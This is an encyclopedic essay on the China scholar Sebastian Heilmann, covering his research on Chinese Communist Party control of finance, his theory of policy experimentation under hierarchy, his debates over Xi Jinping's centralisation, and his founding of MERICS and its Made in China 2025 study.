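# Sebastian Heilmann: China scholar at Trier and founding director of MERICS

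## Training, early research and the chair at Trier

Sebastian Heilmann, born in Offenbach am Main in 1965, is a German political scientist who studies how the Chinese Communist Party governs, especially how it makes economic policy. He has held a chair at the University of Trier since 1999. In 2013 he founded the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, which he ran until 2018. People read him mostly for his explanation of why a communist party that outlived the collapse of its European counterparts in 1989–91 went on to preside over decades of fast growth. In *Red Swan*, his best-known book in English, he argues that the standard models of comparative politics have failed to explain China. Anastasiya Bayok (2018) called the book "a rarity" for this reason.

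Two terms are central to his work. The first, "party-state", means a system in which one ruling party controls the government, courts, army and main economic posts. China has a premier, ministries and a central bank, like other countries, but party bodies operate alongside and above them, and the same people often hold posts in both. Thomas Heberer, who taught East Asian politics at Trier before Heilmann, uses the English "party state" even when writing in German. In *Party State im Reich der Mitte* he explains that it conveys the interlocking of party and state apparatus better than the German *Parteistaat*.

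Leninist organisation means rule by a disciplined, hierarchical party that appoints officials and expects obedience to the centre. Its main instrument is the nomenklatura, the lists of leading posts that party committees can fill and vacate. The head of a state bank therefore answers to a party personnel department, regardless of the bank's statutes, and a party leader who wants a different banking policy can begin by replacing the bankers. Much of what Heilmann found in his first years at Trier concerns the uses and limits of this power.

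### From Tübingen to Hamburg

Heilmann studied political science, Chinese studies and comparative linguistics at Tübingen and Nanjing from 1984 to 1990, then did research at Stanford and in Beijing. He received his doctorate in 1993 from Saarland University under Jürgen Domes, a specialist in the politics of the Chinese Communist Party.

In 1994 the Institute of Asian Studies in Hamburg published Heilmann's *Sozialer Protest in der VR China*, which was very likely his dissertation. The book is about the movement of 5 April 1976, when crowds in Beijing turned their mourning for the late premier Zhou Enlai into a protest against the radical leaders around Mao. Its subtitle places the protest within a "counter-Cultural Revolution" of the 1970s. On that reading, ordinary people had begun to turn against the Cultural Revolution while Mao was still alive, two years before Deng Xiaoping's reforms.

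From 1994 to 1999 he was a research fellow at the Hamburg institute, where he also advised the federal government and the office of the federal president. The job required him to follow Chinese politics month by month. *Chinesische Gratwanderung* (1998), a short article for the institute's journal, covers how the Asian financial crisis was constraining China's reform policy. In a longer article from 1996, he described China as "cadre capitalism" on its way to a post-communist society. In a book of the same year, *Das politische System der VR China im Wandel*, he asked whether Leninist rule could stay stable while markets grew around it. After 1989 many Western scholars had looked for a Chinese "civil society" of the kind that had helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. Heilmann objected in the book that they were overrating how much autonomy Chinese society had.

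He completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Münster in 1999. *Die Politik der Wirtschaftsreformen in China und Russland* (2000) grew out of it and compares the politics of economic reform in the two countries. Both had inherited a Soviet-type planned economy, but only China reformed it with the ruling party still in place, so comparing them is a natural way to study how party rule helps or hinders reform. Any such comparison is weakened by the countries' different starting points. When reform began, most Chinese worked on the land and most Russians in state industry or services, so some of the difference in results would have appeared under any government.

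### The chair and the research groups

Heberer held the Trier professorship from 1992 to 1998, according to his University of Duisburg-Essen page, and Heilmann took over the field in 1999. Trier University's research page lists the chair as "Government - Politics and Economy of China".

His first large project there was a research group on equity market regulation, which ran from 2000 to 2006 and included people from the financial industry in Luxembourg and Frankfurt. The stock market was an unusual but good subject for a scholar of communist parties, because he could study how an old party-state learned to run a new institution that had no place in socialist doctrine. The group published its results in a series called China Analysis. Numbers 3 and 4, both from May 2001, are Heilmann's studies of the Chinese stock market. Number 29, on Chinese legislation, appeared in January 2004, so the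 series averaged nearly ten issues a year over that period.

A wider research group formed around this work. An undated paper, Trier University's *Research Group on the Political Economy of China*, lists eighteen members including Heilmann. It must date from 2008 or later, because it lists Lea Shih as a doctoral candidate and, according to her Trier University CV, she began her doctorate in January 2008. Ten members worked outside universities, including a reporter, a ministry official, a bank economist and two business consultants. Finance was the most common interest. Cuiping Pang studied Chinese investment banks, Anselm Stolte the investment fund industry, Svenja Schlichting the opening of the financial system to the world, and two others capital markets. Other members' interests ranged from media regulation (Shih) and new religious groupings (Kristin Kupfer) to China's policy towards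 the European Union (Bjoern Conrad). Every member had to know Chinese well enough to work from original sources, and the group promised judgements that avoided both "China hype" and "China bashing".

Such ties to banks and business associations provide information that academics rarely get. They also risk biasing research, since financial firms stood to gain from an optimistic view of Chinese markets. Heilmann's writing on the stock market shows little sign of such bias; he described a market built to channel household savings into state companies.

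Public funders paid for the later projects. The German Research Foundation financed one on money laundering in China, on which Shih worked in 2008 and 2009, according to her CV. The federal research ministry then funded a study of Chinese industrial and technology policy as part of a network called "Regieren in China" (Governing China). Biographies of Heilmann date that project to 2010–2013, but Shih's post on it ran from March 2010 to February 2014, so the work continued after he had started in Berlin. Heilmann and Shih published a working paper in 2013 on the rise of Chinese industrial policy since 1978, and wrote an article with Andreas Hofem on the Torch Program, a national scheme of local technology zones.

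Heilmann was a guest researcher at Harvard's Fairbank Center in 2005–2006. He then had two stays as a coordinate research scholar, in February–May 2007 and May–September 2009 according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's page on him. Both stays were part of the project that produced his book with the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry. He was a visiting fellow at Merton College, Oxford, in 2011–2012.

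German students knew Heilmann chiefly for his textbook, *Das politische System der Volksrepublik China*, published in 2002, with a second edition in 2004. Erwin Wickert, a former West German ambassador in Beijing, reviewed the first edition and judged it reliable and indispensable for anyone concerned with the country. He highlighted its warning that organisations often adopt Chinese statistics unchecked, which creates a "dream" of China's unhindered rise to world economic power. The caution about the data was sound, although China did rise. The third edition, in 2016, was a team effort, with eight sections by Shih, including one on the nomenklatura. Heilmann also continued to write for the general public. In his introduction to *Volksrepublik China* (2018), an issue of a German civic-education series, he described a country of contradictions, with smog-bound cities and polluted rivers but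 also the world's largest investments in solar power.

Heilmann's work at Trier also led to *China's Foreign Political and Economic Relations: An Unconventional Global Power* (2014), written with Dirk Schmidt, a senior lecturer at Trier who covered foreign and security policy in the research group. According to ChinaFile's profile of Heilmann, the book brings a European perspective to the international debate about China's rise. That debate is arguably framed largely in American terms.

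### Party control of the financial industry

Heilmann published the most striking result of his stock-market research in *Regulatory Innovation by Leninist Means*, which appeared in The China Quarterly in 2005. He had already laid out much of the evidence in a 2001 German article, *Der chinesische Aktienmarkt*.

Beijing initially lost control of China's stock market, which grew out of local pilot schemes that central leaders tolerated before they approved them. Supervision was divided from the start. The city governments of Shanghai and Shenzhen ran the two exchanges, the central bank oversaw the brokerages, and the State Planning Commission had a say in the quotas for new listings. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the new specialist regulator, had to compete with all of them. Regional party leaders often had the decisive influence over the staff and work of the local supervisory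 offices, which made it hard for officials there to discipline companies those leaders favoured.

After the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, the leadership called a national conference on finance that November, at which one top leader after another said that China's economic security was at stake. The conference resolved to centralise supervision through "vertical leadership", in which each local office answers to its own headquarters and no longer to the local government.

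To enforce this, the party officially established the Central Financial Work Commission in June 1998. Wen Jiabao, then a vice-premier, led the commission, which reported to the party centre and Premier Zhu Rongji and had its secretariat in the central bank. Heilmann noted that even many specialists in Chinese finance had barely heard of it, and he reconstructed its remit partly from party handbooks for internal circulation only. The commission chose and supervised the senior personnel of the main regulators and state financial institutions. It also reorganised their party committees, sent supervisors to important state firms and ran political training, while a sister body handled discipline.

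The party centre explicitly gave it no authority over the content of financial regulation, which remained with the government, and forbade it to interfere in the business decisions of banks and brokerages. It could exercise power through personnel decisions, such as replacing a regulator.

Within those bounds the commission achieved a good deal. It reshuffled the financial establishment several times, and under its protection the CSRC became a national regulator of ministerial rank, with authority over exchanges and brokerages and branch offices that covered areas across provincial borders. To get expertise, the commission loosened the party's hiring rules and recruited people for the CSRC who had trained and worked abroad, did not belong to the party and earned far more than their colleagues. Three came from Hong Kong's securities regulator, and one of those became a vice-chair of the CSRC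 in February 2001. The party thus used its oldest instrument, control over appointments, to build a regulator partly on Hong Kong lines, which is the paradox in the 2005 title. Heilmann called such instruments a "reserve capacity" that Chinese leaders can draw on when they see an organisational crisis.

The commission's share of the credit is harder to judge. Heilmann wrote in 2001 that the reordering of finance could not have succeeded without party control. Yet by his own chronology, a first round of dismissals at banks and brokerages took place in June 1997, and the government merged the CSRC with its parent body and gave it power over the brokerages in April 1998, two months before the commission was officially founded. The premier's backing and the shock of the crisis may explain a fair part of the result. The commission's distinctive contribution was probably to make the change last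 in the provinces, where the old loyalties were strongest.

Its failures lay in what control over appointments cannot reach. According to the 2005 article, the commission gave financial executives no market-based incentives and did not improve the allocation of capital, and it fitted badly with the new forms of corporate governance. The 2001 article shows why the market stayed so hard to police. The state was referee and principal owner at once: in 1999 state shares that nobody could trade made up 36 per cent of all shares, and state bodies and firms held another 26 per cent that changed hands only in special cases. Heilmann identified four conflicting demands on the CSRC:

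- raise capital for state companies and increase the value of the state's holdings;
- from 1999, keep share prices rising so that firms and households would spend;
- suppress manipulation and enforce strict rules, which was its official task;
- keep bad news about companies to a minimum, which nobody said aloud.

The third demand lost out to the others. Supervision was lax when the leadership wanted prices to rise and suddenly tightened after a scandal. Between 1993 and 2000 the CSRC investigated 440 cases and imposed fines of 1.3 billion yuan, about 160 million dollars at the time, in a market worth 581 billion dollars by the end of 2000. A well-chosen official could do little about this, because his instructions conflicted.

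When Wen Jiabao became premier in 2003, his government dissolved the commission he had led. From that year, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory Storm*, China regulated finance through the central bank and three specialist commissions. *Regulatory Innovation by Leninist Means* concludes that the party commission, by laying the foundations of national regulation, had prepared the way for dismantling old socialist institutions.

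Later events support the first half of the argument better than the second. In March 2023 the party announced a Central Financial Commission to lead financial policy and, alongside it, a new Central Financial Work Commission, as Caixin's *China Strengthens Communist Party Oversight of Financial Sector* (2023) reported. The old body was back under its old name twenty years after its dissolution, as one would expect if party control was a reserve capacity rather than a temporary measure until proper regulators were in place. Heilmann had been warier in 2001, when he thought it highly doubtful that China's political economy would allow a depoliticised style of regulation. Daniel Koss of Harvard, whose research Anh Cao describes in *How the Party is Increasing Control of China's Banks*, finds that party inspections under Xi Jinping now put loyalty and politics ahead of profits in the banks. The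 commission of 1998, by contrast, had orders to stay out of the banks' business decisions.

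## How China makes policy: the work with Elizabeth Perry and Red Swan

Control over appointments lets Beijing replace officials who will not carry out a policy, but it does not supply good policies. The Soviet leadership had the same control and still failed to reform its economy. In his work after 2005, much of it done during stays at Harvard, Heilmann studied where China's leaders got policies that worked.

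Heilmann and Perry begin *Embracing Uncertainty*, the opening chapter of their edited volume *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011), with the observers who had wrongly predicted the end of communist rule in China since Mao's death in 1976, and with more urgency after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The party outlasted its counterparts in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and came through the Asian financial crisis, the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the global slump of 2008–9. Most scholars looked to institutions to explain its survival. Andrew Nathan credited orderly succession and outlets for complaint such as petition offices, while Barry Naughton and Dali Yang credited the nomenklatura. Heilmann and Perry object that communist states shared most of their institutions, so these cannot explain why the party survived in China when others fell. Perry told The Wire China in a 2021 interview that the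 party's success "is less about institutions than it is about operations".

In the editors' view, China, unlike the others, had adaptive governance, a government's capacity to adjust its policies and methods to new problems without changing who rules. Heilmann's main contribution was to describe one mechanism behind it in detail.

### From a local trial to a national law

Policy experimentation means trying a policy in selected places first, then revising, spreading or dropping it. Heilmann calls the Chinese version "experimentation under hierarchy", in which the central leadership permits local trials, selects from them and turns those it selects into national policy. He set out the idea in two 2008 articles, *From Local Experiments to National Policy* and *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*.

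A trial can begin with a local official who has a problem to solve or a ministry that wants to test an idea. According to The Tokyo Foundation, Heilmann thought it nearly meaningless to sort trials into bottom-up and top-down, because most have a strong element of both. Trials take three main forms. Ministries issue provisional regulations, which they can withdraw. They also name "experimental points", which are places or firms that try out a single policy. The central government sets up experimental zones such as Shenzhen, whose governments have wide discretion to try many policies at once.

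Once the central government takes an interest, the lead ministry publishes guidelines and usually picks provinces, which pick cities or counties, each of which writes its own plan. If the first results please the ministry, it adds more sites in rounds. It then names the best ones demonstration zones for the rest of the country to copy, which officials call going "from point to surface". National law comes last. If a trial disappoints, the ministry usually just stops adding sites rather than cancelling it.

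Heilmann's own account of enterprise bankruptcy shows how long this can take. State firms had mounting debts in the early 1980s, but they also provided housing, clinics and pensions, which workers stood to lose if their firm closed. Efforts to write national rules began in 1983. The industrial city of Shenyang issued trial rules in 1985, and in August 1986 it declared a small factory bankrupt, the first such case in the People's Republic. That December the national legislature passed a bankruptcy law "for trial implementation", but it covered only state firms, and the courts hardly used it for years. In 1994 the government chose 18 cities for a new trial, in which the money from a bankrupt firm's land went to its workers before its creditors. By 1997 the trial covered 111 cities. A full bankruptcy law came into force only in 2007.

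In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, a working paper on the whole state sector, Heilmann (2008) concedes that such tinkering was wasteful in narrow economic terms. Until the mid-1990s the trials changed managers' incentives and the legal form of companies but left the privileges of state firms alone. He argues that they were still useful because they accustomed managers and bureaucrats to new practices and weakened the old ideology, which let the leadership move quickly when the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization forced it to act. That is plausible but difficult to test, since the government might have acted in 1997 even without the trials. Not everyone in China valued the method. Heilmann's references include a 1997 proposal by Li Shuguang, a legal scholar who later helped draft the bankruptcy law, to abolish experimental points altogether.

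Heilmann also found that policy trials worked where the political elite could profit from supporting private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods. In his view, social goods need both active supervision by society and strict enforcement from the centre. A mayor gains much less from improving village clinics than from attracting factories, which bring revenue and a good record. Wang Shaoguang's chapter in *Mao's Invisible Hand* describes a partial exception in the 2000s, when the government drew on widespread trials to extend cooperative health insurance in the countryside.

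### The guerrilla policy style

*Mao's Invisible Hand* adds the historical claim that China's leaders learned to govern this way during the revolution. The Russian Bolsheviks seized the capital first, and the Soviet army installed most of the East European regimes. The Chinese party, by contrast, spent more than two decades fighting stronger enemies from poor and remote areas, and it survived by improvising. Heilmann and Perry call the resulting habits the guerrilla policy style, after a phrase that the historian Roderick MacFarquhar used at the conference behind the book. A leader with this style assumes that conditions will keep changing and avoids binding commitments. He trusts pilot projects over theory, and he sets the strategy himself but lets local subordinates decide how to carry it out. The editors contrast this "push-and-seize" approach with the "anticipate-and-regulate" approach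 of constitutional states.

Each editor wrote a chapter on one such inheritance. Perry's is about the mass campaign. Deng Xiaoping declared campaigns over in 1978, but Perry finds that the programme to build a "new socialist countryside" still uses a tamer form of them, which she calls "managed campaigns". Like the earlier campaigns, these disregard what villagers want. Heilmann's chapter traces the point-to-surface method back to 1928 and Mao's first rural base in the Jinggang mountains, where standard Leninist prescriptions were of little use and the leaders improvised policy. In the 1950s the centre imposed finished models for everyone to copy, but the older, more open-ended method remained available, and Deng's generation used it to pursue economic growth. Jonathan Mirsky, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, noted the irony that these leaders used Mao's methods for purposes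 Mao would have condemned.

The editors call this style of policy-making "fundamentally dictatorial, opportunistic, and merciless", and say the campaigns that led to the famine of 1959–62 had the same wartime roots. They accept that leadership and ideology decided whether the methods did good or harm. This limits how much the style itself can explain, because if it produced both the famine and the boom, the change of leaders and goals after 1976 must account for much of the difference.

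It is also doubtful that the book does more than suggest a revolutionary origin. Heilmann and Perry start from features of present-day government and work backwards to find their roots, a method that would turn up roots for almost any practice. They themselves note that the style also fits much older Chinese thinking, from the *Book of Changes* to Sunzi's *Art of War*. Evidence from other countries is mixed. Vietnam's communists also fought a long guerrilla war, reformed the economy and kept power. Yugoslavia's partisans won their war too, though it was much shorter, and their state fell apart.

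The timing raises a further difficulty. By the editors' account, leaders who had fought in the revolution dominated politics until the early 1990s. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) counted fewer than ten new centrally backed trials a year on average in the 1980s and 1990s. The number rose steeply from the end of the 1990s and peaked at 76 in 2013, when few of those veterans can still have influenced policy. A large modern bureaucracy carried out most of the trials in this count, although the early reforms may have mattered out of proportion to their number, and habits can outlive the people who formed them.

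### Planning and the Red Swan

In *Maximum Tinkering Under Uncertainty* (2009), Heilmann turned to how China combines trials with long-term priorities, which give the country a direction that experiments alone would not. The financial crisis had by then shaken confidence in Western economic recipes. He developed his answer with Oliver Melton in the 2013 article *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*.

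Heilmann and Melton argue that after 1993 China's planners stopped telling factories what to produce and began to set priorities, coordinate ministries and check results. They disagree with the usual account, in which China moved from plan to market and kept its five-year plans largely as ritual. Ministries, provinces and cities have a great many plans of their own below the national one, and officials draft, review and revise these in a continuous cycle, with the review coming midway through each plan. Planning is compatible with experiment because a plan can set a goal and leave local governments to try different ways of reaching it. What they learn can go into the next revision.

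The plan for 2006–2010 shows the strength and the danger of this style of policymaking. It separated binding targets, which officials had to answer for, from targets that only stated what the government expected. One binding target was to cut energy use per unit of output by about 20 per cent. Provinces found their own ways to meet it, and in the autumn of 2010 some local governments cut off electricity to homes to meet the deadline. Heilmann and Perry had named the tendency to pursue one goal and neglect the side effects as the style's most serious long-term weakness, apart from its undemocratic nature.

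*Red Swan* (2018) brings this work together in one book. Its first chapter is a revised version of *Embracing Uncertainty*, the next two draw on the 2008 articles on experiments, and the work on planning follows. The title adapts Nassim Taleb's term "black swan", a rare event with large consequences that existing models did not predict. Heilmann and Perry had already called China a black swan in 2011, and Heilmann made the swan red because China is a communist state. He argues that Cold War political science sorted countries into dictatorships and democracies, plans and markets, and assumed that communist states had almost no capacity to adapt. He wants scholars to study how governments make policy instead of classifying their regimes. The book argues well against the old categories, but it studies only China, so it cannot show which of the country's many peculiarities made it adaptable.

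In a review of *Red Swan*, Peter Gordon objected that Western systems experiment too. Heilmann knew that they do, since his 2008 article cites a British government report on policy pilots and a book on American social experiments. He considered China distinctive because trials there often come before any law on the subject, and because the central leadership chooses which results the whole country will adopt. American states can copy each other's laws, but no one in Washington selects a successful one for the whole country and promotes the governor behind it.

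Chen, Li and Zhu (2024) object from the opposite side in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*. They name Heilmann among scholars who depict reform as orchestrated by a powerful centre, and reply that many important reforms came from farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials acting on their own initiative. The best-known example is the return to family farming, which villagers in Anhui province began in secret in 1978. They also find that institutional change from below was associated with faster productivity growth, and change from above with faster capital accumulation.

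*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses 3.7 million government documents to trace 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020. Of the policies in local governments' portfolios, 82 per cent had begun as local initiatives, and 74 per cent of those spread from one local government to another without any explicit action by Beijing. So about three-fifths of the policies in local portfolios never went through the central selection that Heilmann describes. His model covers the policies that became national, which are only part of China's policy process.

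The hierarchy still mattered in another form, though. In their summary of the work, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report that other places adopted a policy about 40 per cent less often once the official who had created it left his post. Officials were apparently promoting their own policies to win credit with superiors, whose power over appointments therefore rewarded initiative as well as obedience.

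### How well the centre learns

Experimentation under hierarchy should produce good policy only if Beijing reads the results correctly. Wang and Yang, economists at Chicago and Harvard, tested this by building a database from 19,812 government documents. It covers 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The average trial had more than two rounds and lasted 2.25 years. Of the trials that had ended, 53.9 per cent became national policy, so the process did screen out many policies. A trial of emissions trading began in 2011 in five cities and two provinces and led to a national scheme in 2021. Another gave counties more power over their budgets and reached 1,246 of them in more than ten rounds, but the centre let it end in 2015.

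They first checked whether the test sites were typical by comparing income per head in the chosen places, in the year before each trial, with that in places that did not take part. In 80.7 per cent of the trials the chosen places were richer on average, although the planning commission's rules call for a balanced selection. Conflicting incentives within the hierarchy account for nearly half of this bias. Ambitious local leaders sought to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political ties.

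The second test was whether officials made a special effort during a trial. Wang and Yang found that local governments spent almost 5 per cent more in the policy area being tried out, especially where the leader had good prospects of promotion. The extra spending stopped when the policy went national.

A careful government could correct for both of these, but the evidence is that Beijing does so only in part. Trials were much more likely to become national policy if they took place in favoured places, or if their sites happened to receive a windfall from land sales, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the national launch, places that resembled the test sites gained the most. In the final version of the study, Wang and Yang (2025) conclude that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the outcomes.

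One can defend the choice of rich cities on Heilmann's own terms. He always described these trials as political, and a reformer who needs to win over sceptics will sensibly begin where success is likely. But this does not explain why a windfall then misleads the central government. In 30.7 per cent of the trials, Beijing had published a detailed timetable for the national launch before the trial began, so these were hardly tests. Only 19.2 per cent of trials took up themes from the national five-year plans, which suggests a looser link between plan and experiment than one might expect from the article with Melton, although the count leaves out the many lesser plans.

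### Local experiment under Xi Jinping

Since Xi Jinping became party leader in late 2012, his government has favoured "top-level design", the leadership's phrase for policy planned at the centre and passed down. The number of new policy trials fell from a peak of 76 in 2013 to little more than half that by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the fall to ministries taking direct control of their local offices' staff and money. This "vertical leadership", which Heilmann had seen arrive in financial regulation in 1997, leaves local governments less to experiment with.

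The larger collection of documents shows the same turn. Luo and colleagues found that the share of top-down policies in local portfolios rose by 40 per cent after 2013, though their later summary puts the rise at about 30 per cent. The average central directive reached nearly three times as many cities as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy its wording. Promotion incentives explain much of this. Before 2013, an official who was clearly more innovative than his peers (by one standard deviation) had about 8 per cent better prospects of promotion. After 2013, that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one.

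Luo and colleagues also estimate the cost of centralising industrial policy. Top-down policies matched local industry and private investment 18 to 22 per cent less well than local policies did. Some provinces with little wind, for instance, built wind farms because Beijing had told them to. Centralisation had one benefit, since rival officials who had refused to copy each other's ideas would adopt the same idea from Beijing. The costs still outweighed the benefits by more than four to one, with some 400 billion yuan in lost output. In their 2025 paper, Luo and colleagues call this comparison a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and it leaves out some aims of central control. For example, a leadership worried about American export controls may accept a poor fit with local conditions so that China can make its own chips.

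Other scholars think experimentation has changed form more than it has disappeared. In *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, Tsai and Lin add a third element, "nationwide coordinated work", to Heilmann's model trials and their spread. The centre publishes a document on a reform, and localities then draw up their own policies within its direction and report back on their experience. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Institutionalized trial and error*, find a turn to rule-based experimentation in China's rural reform zones. Both accounts leave room for local knowledge, but mainly on issues Beijing has already chosen.

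The disagreement is partly about what counts as "experimentation". According to *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023), some scholars reserve the term for what higher levels initiate, while others believe that those levels only select from what has already worked at the grassroots. A good deal of experimentation survives under Xi by the first definition, but it has declined steeply by the second, at least in official documents. Both counts rely on such documents and stop in 2020, and officials who try something without permission now have more reason to leave it out of their reports.

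Heilmann wrote in 2008 that the process requires a central leadership that "encourages and protects broad-based local initiative". By 2015, well before these figures were available, he was publicly warning about Xi's course.

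## Founding and leading MERICS, 2013–2018

Heilmann gave these warnings when the think tank he led was less than two years old. Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, had opened the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in central Berlin on 15 November 2013, with Heilmann as founding director.

According to Stiftung Mercator, Germany lacked research on contemporary China despite the two countries' close economic and political ties. Wolfgang Rohe, who chairs the foundation's executive board, went further in MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023), saying that no German institution had offered information on today's China that was both academically sound and practically relevant. That is a little unfair to the Hamburg institute where Heilmann had worked in the 1990s, but the institute covered all of Asia, whereas MERICS could put all its staff on China.

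Stiftung Mercator could afford this. In 2013 it approved about 62 million euros for 126 projects, or roughly half a million each, according to its *Zahlen, Daten, Fakten*. It spent 18.4 million on MERICS in the first five years and 33 million over the first ten. According to MERICS's *Governance*, the foundation is the institute's sole shareholder and nominates one member of an advisory board of diplomats, academics, business people and journalists. It was also the institute's only owner and main source of money under Heilmann.

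By late 2018 the institute had nearly 30 permanent staff. They advised members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery, federal ministries and industry associations, and testified before the German and British parliaments and the US Congress. They also addressed the public through long "Papers on China", shorter briefings, a blog and a podcast.

Some MERICS staff came from Heilmann's Trier research group. Lea Shih moved to Berlin in April 2014 and stayed until December 2018. Björn Conrad co-wrote two of the institute's main publications. Kristin Shi-Kupfer, listed in the Trier group as Kristin Kupfer, headed research on public policy and society from 2013 to 2020, according to MERICS's *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*.

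### Was Xi reversing reform?

In 2015 Heilmann argued that Xi Jinping had put China into *Schubumkehr*, an aircraft's reverse thrust. The party was tightening control over the media, universities and NGOs at home while becoming very active in diplomacy and investment abroad. He defended the idea that summer against Eberhard Sandschneider, research director of the German Council on Foreign Relations, in a conversation published in the council's magazine as *Das ist eine Bombe* (Internationale Politik, 2015).

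Sandschneider thought the thesis was wrong because none of this was new. The party had gone through such phases before, as in its campaign against "spiritual pollution" in the early 1980s, and Xi was no harsher than his predecessors were towards the Falun Gong religious movement. Heilmann replied that Western readers had taken the party's 2013 reform programme as a purely economic document and missed its main aim, to discipline and renew the party. Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin had welcomed some Western influence, whereas Xi's leadership now treated foreign educational bodies and NGOs as potentially hostile.

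They also disagreed about local experimentation. Heilmann said that local officials had stopped acting, partly for fear of the anti-corruption campaign, and that China was losing the decentralised initiative that had made it adaptable. Sandschneider answered that officials had also avoided attention in the 1980s, and that solutions had always come from above, since localities ran the trials but the centre imposed the results. This was a shrewd reply because it is close to Heilmann's own theory of experimentation under hierarchy. But later figures on policy trials and promotions support Heilmann on this point.

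The two were closer on whether China's model was failing than the occasion suggested. Heilmann called the combination of debt, an ageing population and expensive welfare promises "a bomb", and Sandschneider called it an atom bomb. But Sandschneider also considered the government's achievements gigantic and doubted that many other kinds of regime could have matched them. Heilmann conceded that outsiders had systematically underestimated the party since 1978, but said that if Xi's programme failed, collapse would be the only possibility left.

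He was more measured about the economy in *In Search of a New Model* (Berlin Policy Journal, 2015), which describes four possible courses for it. The government hoped for a slow, managed decline in growth. A better outcome would be a short dip followed by steadier growth, but this required the party to hand assets and decisions to private firms, which Heilmann thought it would not do. He considered a sudden crash unlikely. He thought Beijing would most probably put off reform with another round of stimulus, as it had done after 2008, and end up with more debt, idle factories and stagnation, like Japan after 1990 but with a greater risk of political upheaval.

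German colleagues were sceptical of this sort of forecast. Holbig and Schachtschneider (2016), writing in *ASIEN*, cited Heilmann among analysts who expected growing unrest. They noted that people had been predicting a Chinese economic crisis for at least a decade, while a deep restructuring of party and state organs went largely unnoticed. Their criticism is fair as a response to predictions of collapse but less fair to Heilmann, who had himself told Sandschneider that the West was overlooking the party's renewal.

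The American legal scholar Carl Minzner also saw a turn, arguing in July 2015 that China was unwinding the reforms that had brought growth and openness. In an October 2024 essay listed by the Journal of Democracy, he calls the new period an age of "counterreform" and says it has made the country weaker and less stable.

### Leadership under Xi

Heilmann developed the thesis more fully in *China's Core Executive* (2016), a collection of conference essays he edited with Matthias Stepan. The "core executive" means the leaders and offices that rank above the ministries and settle conflicts between them. Contributors included Roderick MacFarquhar, Barry Naughton and Joseph Fewsmith.

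Heilmann's introduction explains Xi's centralisation from the point of view of party leaders, whereas Western scholars had mostly watched for signs of liberalisation. The leaders saw a party that had been losing control since the 1980s, as corrupt networks of officials and businessmen bypassed the chain of command. By 2012 the party was in a severe crisis, and Xi demanded a clear mandate to end it, including command of the military from his first day. He then moved decisions from government bodies to party headquarters.

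Xi allowed local experiments and even praised them in public, but in Heilmann's account officials stopped attempting them because they no longer had a good reason to take the risk. He worried that a system run this way would be worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. He also thought that only parts of the economic half of the 2013 programme had been carried out. A few months earlier, his MERICS colleague Sandra Heep had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Marketisation under the party's command*, finding that the party had implemented a large part of its reform agenda, although not the opening that the West had hoped for.

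In the last chapter Heilmann, Conrad and Mikko Huotari describe four futures for the next three to ten years, each named after a leader:

- the "Xi system", a centralised and disciplined party and security state;
- the "Deng system", with looser control and a return to experiment;
- the "Putin system", in which a strong man relies on the security services and nationalism;
- the "Yeltsin system", in which the party falls apart and oligarchs rule behind a democratic façade.

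They expected the Xi system to last until 2018. They thought poor growth or failed reforms would force Xi between 2018 and 2025 to give local governments more say over the economy, though not over politics or security. They called collapse a "definite possibility" if his agenda visibly failed, and ruled out a gradual move to Western-style democracy for the foreseeable future.

The political half of this has held up well, but the policy documents up to 2020 show little sign of the economic concessions. Heilmann and his co-authors seem to have assumed that the leadership would retreat from centralising once it saw the drawbacks, but these were spread over hundreds of cities, and the leadership had other aims, such as control.

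Heilmann edited the handbook *China's Political System* (2017) with a team from MERICS. It gave English readers a counterpart to his German textbook, with chapters on party and state institutions, leadership, the economy, society and policy-making. The handbook treats the party-state as a working system with its own methods, as *Red Swan* did a year later.

### The study of Made in China 2025

Five of Heilmann's staff, Jost Wübbeke, Mirjam Meissner, Max Zenglein, Jaqueline Ives and Conrad, wrote the institute's most influential publication under his leadership, *Made in China 2025* (2016). The study examines what the industrial plan of the same name, which Beijing published in May 2015 to become a leader in advanced manufacturing, would mean for countries that already led in the field. The team read the government documents, interviewed more than 60 people in companies, associations and political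 institutions, tracked patents and subsidies, and made case studies of industrial robots, industrial software and 3D printing.

The MERICS paper "Made in China 2025" mainly found that the Chinese industrial plan of the same name aimed to replace foreign technology with Chinese technology at home and then compete abroad. Semi-official documents set targets for domestic producers' share of the Chinese market in 2025: 40 per cent for mobile phone chips, 70 per cent for industrial robots and 80 per cent for renewable energy equipment. China also committed far more money than Germany. A single national fund for semiconductors had 139 billion yuan, about 19 billion euros, while the German government had so far spent 200 million euros on research into comparable manufacturing technology.

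The team measured countries' exposure by the share of manufacturing in GDP and the share of high-tech industries in manufacturing. Countries that scored high on both were the most exposed, and six stood out: the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Japan and South Korea. In each of them, the high- and medium-tech industries that Beijing had singled out produced more than 40 per cent of industrial value added.

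This simple measure shows how much a country has at stake, but not how likely it is to lose it. It leaves out how far Chinese firms lagged in each industry and how much each country sold to China. It also counts a Czech plant that makes parts for a German carmaker the same as a Japanese firm with its own patents.

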